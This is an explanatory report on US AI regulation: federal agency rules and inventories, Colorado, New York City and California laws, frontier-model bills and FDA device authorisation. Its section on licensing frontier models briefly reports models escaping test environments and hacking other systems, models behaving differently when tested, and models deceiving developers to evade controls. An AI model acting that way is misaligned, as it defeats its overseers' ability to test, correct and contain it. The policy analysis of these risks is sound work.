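The main AI rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued in April 2025. No later amendment appears to have changed its test for high-impact AI. The memo replaced a Biden-era one and merged its separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the policy is aimed at software used mainly for its AI capabilities, not at other software that contains some AI.

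AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, says this covers areas including civil rights and privacy, health and safety, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes.

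A tool that recommends whether to approve disability benefits would clearly affect access to a government programme, so the agency has to decide whether the recommendation is "a principal basis" for the decision. The word "a" allows for more than one, so a medical report and the software's recommendation could both qualify if an officer relies on them equally. But an agency could argue that the medical report settles the case and the recommendation only helps the officer find the relevant page.

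The memo makes some of these arguments harder by listing purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, running safety-critical parts of infrastructure such as power grids, assessing risks about individuals in law enforcement, and deciding on applications for federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use, but has to explain why. The government's inventory then lists the system as "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-Impact".

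### What agencies must do, and when they must stop

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to apply a set of minimum practices to their high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions close to those of real use. For the disability tool, this would mean past claims with known correct outcomes.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment, covering matters such as the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its effects on privacy and civil rights.
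3. Monitor the system in use for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it and check that they can interpret its output.
5. Provide human oversight, with someone able to intervene and accountable for doing so.
6. Give people affected by a decision a way to appeal or seek a remedy.
7. Ask users and the public for feedback and take it into account.

The US rules require the same seven practices for every high-impact system, whether it recognizes faces or ranks research grants, although the agency can vary how thoroughly it carries them out. This resembles the EU's high-risk tier, which a system either falls into or doesn't. Canada instead adds duties as the impact level rises, and some apply even at Level I.

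The US duty to stop using failing AI is firmer than anything in the 2023 Canadian text. OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level until it complies. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the AI. For example, the agency would have to switch off the disability tool if it kept recommending refusals for people with a certain condition and nobody could fix it.

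The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The waiver must also be made public.

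The US rules put Chief AI Officers in an awkward position, because they decide whether a system may skip its safety checks and are also expected to promote AI in their agency. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes an April 2025 White House fact sheet that describes them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". In Canada, a department that wants an exception has to ask an outside board. That board may be generous, but it has less reason to want any particular system to go ahead.

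There appears to be no government-wide count of the waivers or extensions that agencies have granted since the April 2026 deadline. Each agency publishes its own, so finding out how often waivers are granted would mean checking every agency's website. Without that, the public also doesn't know whether any agency has switched off a system because of the memo.

### What the US inventories contain

The best evidence on how agencies apply the test comes from their AI inventories, which they must update every year. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the Canadian study, compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. The number of entries grew from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611. The study's percentages imply that only about 227 of the 2025 entries, or 6%, were high-impact systems already deployed. Agencies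 had presumed another 110 to be high-impact and then decided they were not.

The inventories have no permanent identification numbers, so the researchers matched entries by name and description. Of the systems that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they could trace 272 to 2025. Agencies then classified 228 of these as high-impact, put 16 in the "presumed but not" category, and classified 28 as not high-impact. About one in six left the strictest tier, even though the new definition covers much the same effects as the old ones.

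Once a system left the tier, its agency no longer had to answer the inventory's questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. The 28 systems that moved furthest needed no written justification, and 18 had none. Some of these changes may have been correct, because agencies could have been too cautious in 2024, but readers of the inventory cannot tell which.

Even where agencies had to give reasons, many did not discuss the system. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its "presumed but not" entries, which repeated the definition of high-impact AI and stated that the output did not meet it. One of these entries was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial search service. The department classified Accurint as rights-impacting in 2024 and as not high-impact in 2025, although it described the outputs identically in both years.

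Other agencies relied on the people who use the output. For one Department of Homeland Security system, the justification was that staff could use the results only as investigative leads and not as a "determining factor" in enforcement. That may well be the official policy, but the entry does not describe how an analyst weighs a match against other evidence. The hiring experiments showed that people can absorb a system's bias even when they are free to ignore its recommendations.

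The test is especially hard to apply to tools that sort cases. The Social Security Administration has a model that finds disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and other models that flag decisions likely to be wrong. A person still makes every final decision, but a claimant whose case the first model passes over may wait longer, even if the model doesn't affect the eventual decision. Agencies classified almost half of the case-sorting tools in the inventory as high-impact, so they either disagree about how to classify these tools or have very different ones.

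The clearest inconsistency concerns PATTERN, which estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. In the 2025 inventory, the Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, part of the same department, did not. The two offices may use the score for different purposes, which the definition allows for, but both entries described the output as a recidivism risk score. Prisoners could reasonably expect the Bureau, which holds them, to apply at least as strict a standard.

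### Blank answers

Many entries for systems that stayed in the high-impact tier were also incomplete. Of the deployed high-impact systems, 102 (45%) had no answer to the question about potential impacts. Established training for operators was reported for only 18%. A pre-deployment assessment is meant to identify impacts before a tool affects anyone, but Homeland Security was already using a résumé-screening tool when it wrote that the potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

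Agencies compiled the 2025 inventory before the April 2026 deadline, so a missing assessment was not necessarily a breach. An agency might also have done the assessment without reporting it. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks. Some departments seem to have been well short of compliance a few months before the deadline, or at least could not show otherwise. The next inventory should be a much better test.

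Whether an answer improved or disappeared between 2024 and 2025 depended more on the agency than on the system. The Department of Justice left the question about personal data blank for every system required to answer it in 2024, then answered it for all of them in 2025. Veterans Affairs did nearly the opposite. Its 2024 entry for a score based on patients' medical records described the data in detail, including laboratory results and social history, and named race, sex, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model. The 2025 entry left all of this blank. As Das and colleagues point out, each release replaces the last one instead of amending it, so someone who read only the 2025 inventory would know less about this system than someone who read the 2024 one.

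The 2025 inventory also dropped a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement. In 2024, the answer was no for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 version moved common commercial tools into a separate file, where each agency reports whether it uses AI for tasks such as summarising reports. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file doesn't record what data they give it or who checks the results. If an official used such a tool to summarise a disability claim before refusing it, the inventory might not show this.

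According to the study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed. Agencies had little practice at that early stage, but the later blanks suggest that experience alone has not solved the problem.

### Is a score or a legal test better?

Canada's numerical score is more consistent in that two departments that give the same answers about a system get the same level. Under the American test, two offices in one department can look at the same risk score and reach opposite conclusions, as happened with PATTERN. But Canadian officials can still disagree about the answers. They may agree that 51% is Level III and still disagree about whether losing a benefit for six months has a moderate or a high impact.

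A legal test handles unusual cases better than a scored questionnaire. If a tool needs almost no data but its output decides whether someone goes to prison, an American agency can call it high-impact, whereas under the Canadian system the tool must first score enough points on other questions. Lawyers can also extend a legal definition to new kinds of AI without rewriting a questionnaire. This flexibility is of little value, however, if an agency uses it to repeat one sentence 32 times.

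Both systems are easy to game. A Canadian department near a cut-off has a strong incentive to lower its score by a few points, because a person would then no longer have to decide each case, though some duties would remain, including the published assessment. A US agency gains more from a single judgement. If it decides that the disability tool is not a "principal basis", it no longer has to follow any of the seven practices or answer most of the questions that could show the judgement was wrong.

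The Canadian method is also easier for an outsider to check. The questionnaire is available under an open licence, so a researcher can take a department's published answers, change one that looks too optimistic and see whether the impact level changes. An American agency's statement that an output is not a principal basis for a decision has no score to recalculate. Button notes that the Canadian directive's own reviews have criticised the lack of independent verification. A researcher's recalculation would not bind anyone, but it would give a journalist or a claimant's lawyer something specific to ask about.

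For these reasons, a published score seems the better starting point, provided that certain uses are placed in a high level whatever their total. Canada could also remove one of the score's worst features by changing a single instruction, so that an unknown answer gets the highest score instead of the lowest. A department would then have a reason to find out how its software works before using it on claimants. In the US, Das and colleagues recommend that agencies give a reason every time they reclassify a system and keep earlier versions of each entry, though this would not stop an agency from giving a bad reason.

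## Colorado, New York City and the 2026 bills in Congress

The White House memorandum on high-impact AI binds only federal agencies, so the duties of private employers, landlords and lenders in the United States come mostly from state and city law. Colorado went furthest in 2024 with a general law on high-risk AI, but repealed it before it applied to anyone.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's first AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the areas for these decisions as education, employment, financial services, healthcare, housing, insurance and others of similar importance. A Denver retailer that used software to rank job applicants would have been the deployer of a high-risk system, much as it would be in France.

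The Act required the tool's developer to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to give the retailer the documents it needed to assess the tool. The retailer owed the same duty of care and also needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment. It had to repeat the assessment every year and after a substantial modification. It also had to tell applicants about the tool, give reasons for a rejection, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

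The duty of care drew the most serious legal challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. The Act's start date had already moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, mentions failed attempts to amend the Act in 2025. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

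### What the new Colorado law keeps

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). 葉's Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026) describes most of the remaining duties.

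| | 2024 Act (repealed) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after substantial modifications | None |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
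| Explanation of an adverse result | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | "Meaningful human review" on request |
| Small deployers | Partly exempt | No exemption |

Before the tool is used, the developer must still describe its intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and proper use, and the Denver retailer must still notify applicants. But the new law does not require either company to test whether the tool treats women worse than men. It relies on rejected applicants to notice a problem and ask for a review, and the reviewer will start with an application the software has already marked down. The hiring experiments give little reason to expect that reviewer to judge independently.

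Discrimination remains illegal under other state law. If an applicant wins a discrimination case over the tool, the developer and the retailer share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the retailer used the tool as intended. The new law doesn't let applicants sue for breaches of its own duties, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

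The law's scope depends on the meaning of "materially influence". An output materially influences a decision if it has more than a trivial effect on it, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. In August, the attorney general's office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for "more than trivial". It published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

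The attorney general's office must adopt disclosure rules by the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, but final rules do not appear to have come out by early December. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between publication and compliance. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber is right that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions, but the period for correcting violations already protects a company that makes an honest mistake, and most of the remaining duties are sending notices and keeping records.

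### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires the kind of check that Colorado gave up. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites before using the tool, and penalties start at $500. *Pramana* (2026) adds that employers must give candidates ten business days' notice.

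The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it by dividing the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. If a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median.

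US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity. The employer in the example could post its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing it under ordinary discrimination law could use that figure as evidence.

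The rules also leave open what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or only part of it. If a tool recommends men and women equally often but recruiters pick mostly men from its list, an audit of the tool alone would miss the imbalance.

### Employers that post nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the documents the law requires at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

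The study found no audit for more than 95% of these employers, but it could not show that any of them were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts the score equally with an interview can decide that it isn't covered. It does not have to tell anyone, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it gives the score.

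The 18 reports could therefore reflect very different levels of compliance. If only those 18 employers used a covered tool, all of them complied. If 10% of the 391 employers used one, about 21 broke the law, and if half used one, about 178 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report can mean that an employer was exempt, broke the law or used no software at all.

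This discretion also distorts the published results. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result has a good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law never covered it.

The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had mostly failed to tell the difference, even though a regulator can ask questions that students cannot. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline were misdirected.

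The auditors found 17 potential violations but had not proved them. Still, the department had found only one at the same companies, which suggests that the low number of known breaches was due in large part to how the department looked for them.

The city could fix much of this by making every employer with hiring software post either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one. A false statement would also be easier to punish than silence. The EU's similar rule for providers that exempt themselves at least creates a public entry.

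### When California counts a person as involved

California's rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy agency wrote, define human involvement more precisely than Colorado's law or Article 14 of the AI Act. They apply when a business uses technology to replace a human decision, or to "substantially replace" one by deciding without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

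1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Even a senior recruiter fails the second condition if they click "approve" on every rejection. The loan officer who spent 42 seconds on the electrician's application might also fail it.

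If a recruiter at a Californian retailer meets all three conditions, the ranking tool falls outside the definition, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply to it. Zweifel-Keegan describes the Californian and Colorado thresholds as "vastly different". In Colorado, a ranking that affects who gets an interview is likely to count as material influence even if a careful recruiter makes the choice.

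Unlike the AI Act, California's approach gives businesses a reason to pay for real review. However, each business judges its own reviewers, just as New York City employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. There is also little evidence of a recruiter's analysis unless someone records it.

A business that uses such technology for a significant decision, such as hiring or lending, must complete a risk assessment before it starts. The assessment must set out the purpose, data, benefits, possible harm to people and safeguards, and record whether the business will go ahead. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits. The business weighs the risks and benefits itself and needs no approval. For uses that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

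### Three bills on the most capable models

These state and city laws regulate decisions about individuals. The main AI bills now before Congress instead address the risk that a "frontier" model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, could escape its developer's control or help someone attack a power grid. The bills would let the federal government keep such a model off the market.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three leading proposals on 4 December. None had become law by then, and none appears to have since. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July.

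| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Plans to release an advanced model | Developing the most advanced models, with duties that grow with the developer's size (July version) | Plans to deploy a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
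| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| What stops a release | The lack of an approval | A government decision to block a dangerous model | A government decision that the model is unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act is a true licensing law because a developer may not release its model until the regulator approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release its model unless the government acts to stop it. Hashim and colleagues also note that the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that blocked a model would therefore have to defend its decision without pointing to a published limit that the model had exceeded.

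The SAFE AI Act draft combines blocking powers with government-set standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved. This could in effect stop a company from fully automating its AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties.

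The timetables are a weakness of both bills. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would not face the full rules until September 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines, giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing the verification organisations (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the July text established the Under Secretary's office in a single line among the definitions. The office could easily miss its deadlines because it would have to hire staff and write all three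 sets of rules in the same six months.

The bills' approach to state law has also changed. A draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois, for example, could keep its new requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The bills may lose Republican votes as a result. Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July but is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, and the SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

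### The White House accord

The companies' federal commitments are voluntary for now. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists the six companies that have agreed to act on the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

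The accord's great advantage is speed, since the auditors should be in place before Congress votes on any of the three bills. But the companies will choose and pay their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and it would not be illegal for a company to break its promise. Hiring an auditor also does not stop a release if the auditor finds something alarming.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a separate federal framework for frontier models is voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Hashim and colleagues similarly think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, Congress is partly choosing between a licence with public rules and one without them. Without public rules, a developer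 cannot easily challenge a refusal, and the public cannot tell whether a model was approved because it was safe or because its developer was on good terms with the White House.

### Should a frontier model need a licence?

The best argument for licensing is that some harm cannot be put right afterwards. A fine or a lawsuit can compensate a rejected job applicant, but not the victims of an engineered epidemic, and no AI company could pay for the damage. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them. US law already requires companies to get permission before selling many medical devices that could harm far fewer people.

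Another argument is that companies are poor judges of their own products when they are racing each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in an open letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups want the government to set binding standards, with independent evaluations before deployment. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that the law should require every AI developer to have independent monitors inside the company. A company that takes its time over safety would then be less likely to lose customers to one that doesn't.

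The strongest objection is that nobody can yet test a model well enough to license it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million independent trials without a disaster. Testers also have to think of the right trials, and a model might behave differently when it detects it is being tested. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls as a possible "critical safety incident", so its sponsors take this risk seriously. A licence based on weak tests could do harm by persuading customers and officials that a model is safe, much as Green argues nominal human oversight does.

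Licensing can also come too late. Jacobs's office partly justifies its bill by citing models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A check before release would not have prevented that, because a model can do damage while it is still being tested. The SAFE AI Act draft partly addresses this problem by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, although a model could still escape during those tests.

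Requiring approval for each new version of a model could also delay urgent fixes. Developers update their models often, and a fix for a dangerous fault might have to wait in the same queue as a new product. Large companies can absorb the delay and the legal fees more easily than start-ups can. Foreign developers could publish comparable models without US government approval. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

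These objections bear more on how to design a licence than on whether to have one. A narrow law could cover only the few developers of the most capable models, let security fixes through at once and give the regulator a deadline. Weak tests are a reason to be cautious about what an approval proves, but they can still identify some dangerous models, and the regulator needs the power to stop those. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer, because no domestic licence can deal with it.

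In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could forestall stronger rules later.

New York's experience is a good reason for Congress not to let developers decide whether a law covers them. A threshold that outsiders can check, such as a developer's size or the computing power used in training, would leave less room for argument than a test of how much a model "assists" someone. It would sometimes cover a harmless model or miss a small but dangerous one, so the regulator would also need the power to cover additional models.

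## Medical devices: authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration

The United States already licenses AI-enabled medical devices through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first device it authorised dates from 1995, so the agency has the longest record of what state approval of AI achieves. A company needs FDA authorisation before it can sell software in the US that finds tumours in X-rays, whereas the EU's AI Act lets the provider of a hiring tool sign its own declaration of compliance.

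### Three classes and three routes

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Tongue depressors are in Class I, pacemakers are in Class III, and most AI-enabled devices are in Class II. In every class, manufacturers must register with the FDA, report harm to patients and follow quality rules.

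The route to market determines what else a manufacturer must prove. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026.

| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer must show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
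| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Safety and effectiveness in its own right | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

In a 510(k) submission, a company compares its product with an older one, called the predicate. For software that detects lung nodules, the company would compare the two products' intended use, technology and test results. It does not need to try the software on new patients, or to show that patients do better when their doctors use it.

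Each new device can then serve as a predicate for others. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created product categories that later accounted for 181 clearances through the 510(k) route. This avoids a lot of repeated testing if the first device was good, but later clearances can also rest on weak evidence. Earlier research that Alshahrani cites traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products that contained no AI.

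Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The list has 1,614 entries but fewer products, because a new version can have its own entry. Alshahrani estimates that it contains 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are imaging machines, such as ultrasound scanners, with AI built in. Their users may not realise that AI has processed the image.

### When a doctor's review takes software out of regulation

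Some medical software needs none of these routes, because a 2016 law excludes it from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
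3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to them. Software that advises patients remains a device.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition gives human review a legal effect that it lacks under the AI Act, where a ranking tool stays in the high-risk tier even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients their data came from, and what information is missing for the patient in question. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because a doctor would not have time to check its reasoning.

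The FDA interprets the third condition to mean that software should offer a doctor options, so a program that gives one specific answer is a device. The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Small changes can bring back enforcement, as these examples from the guidance show.

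| Software the FDA would leave alone | Change that makes it a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | It analyses the image itself |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | It also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

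Lawyers who advise developers find the new policy too uncertain. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain how to judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. It adds that many people think the FDA's reading of the law goes further than Congress intended. The agency has kept that reading, so a developer whose product gives a single recommendation is relying on a promise in non-binding guidance. The FDA has changed its mind quickly before. According to the National Law Review, the guidance loosened positions that the agency had firmly defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

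The opposite criticism is that too much software now escapes review. The DocNotes blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) accepts that doctors should understand why software recommends something, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real.

There is more evidence for this second criticism. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, but many recruiters in the hiring experiments followed biased recommendations even though they were not dealing with emergencies. Like the AI Act's oversight article, the fourth condition concerns what the software allows a person to do. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". A single recommendation probably makes automation bias worse, because the doctor only has to agree with it instead of choosing from a list.

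A developer that decides its software is not a medical device does not apply for clearance, so patients may find no public record of that decision.

### What a new submission is for, and how to avoid one

The FDA authorises a device as it is on the day of the decision. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission when a software modification could significantly alter the device's safety and effectiveness. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not require one, but retraining the model might, so a company that retrains twice a year could spend much of its time waiting for FDA decisions.

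Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers modify a device without a new submission if they follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the original submission. The Federal Register (2024) notice of the agency's guidance lists three parts of the plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

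Suppose a company sells software that marks adults' chest X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at those patients first. The FDA has cleared it with a stated minimum sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it must detect at least nine in ten collapsed lungs. The numbers here are invented, but the plan could look like this:

- **Planned modifications.** The company will retrain the model up to twice a year on new X-rays of adults, taken with the types of machine that the clearance covers. It will not change what the model looks for.
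- **Test protocol.** Radiologists will label 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 1,000 that don't, none of which the company may use for training. A new version passes on sensitivity only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 90%. With 400 X-rays, it has to detect at least 372 of the collapsed lungs. The protocol also limits false alarms, and explains how the company will inform hospitals and restore the old version if necessary.
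- **Impact assessment.** Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model trained on more hospital X-rays might learn to recognise the drain instead of the lung. It would then score well on patients whom doctors had already treated and miss new ones. The company will therefore report results separately for patients without a drain.

In spring, the company adds 20,000 X-rays from three more hospitals. The new version detects 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%, with a confidence interval from 91% to 96%. If it passes the other tests too, the company can release it without asking the FDA. If it had detected only 368, its measured sensitivity would have been 92%, but the interval would have started at 89%, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

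In autumn, a children's hospital wants to buy the software, so the company retrains the model on children's X-rays as well. The plan covers only adults, so the new version falls outside it even if it detects 97% of collapsed lungs. The company needs a new 510(k) clearance because children's chests look different and a fault could delay their treatment.

The FDA reads the plan before authorising the device, so it can refuse a plan that is too vague. The EU has no such check for systems that providers assess themselves.

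Even under a precise plan, a company could get a version to pass by luck if it tried enough of them. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a one in 40 chance of detecting 372 or more of the 400 collapsed lungs. If the company tried 20 such versions, each on a different set of X-rays, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 40%. The protocol should therefore also limit the number of attempts, or at least require the company to report them all.

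### Recalls and missing trials

A recall soon after authorisation can be a sign that the FDA's review missed a problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within 458 days of authorisation. A recall can mean removing a device from hospitals or correcting it, for example with a software fix.

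Companies had recalled 7.8% of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of the 505 devices with one. The rate was 7.2% for the remaining 180 devices, whose public documents did not contain this information.

The evidence for the value of clinical studies is weaker than this threefold difference suggests. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of software-only devices, so part of the difference may be due to which kinds of device had studies. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such features, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, largely overlap.

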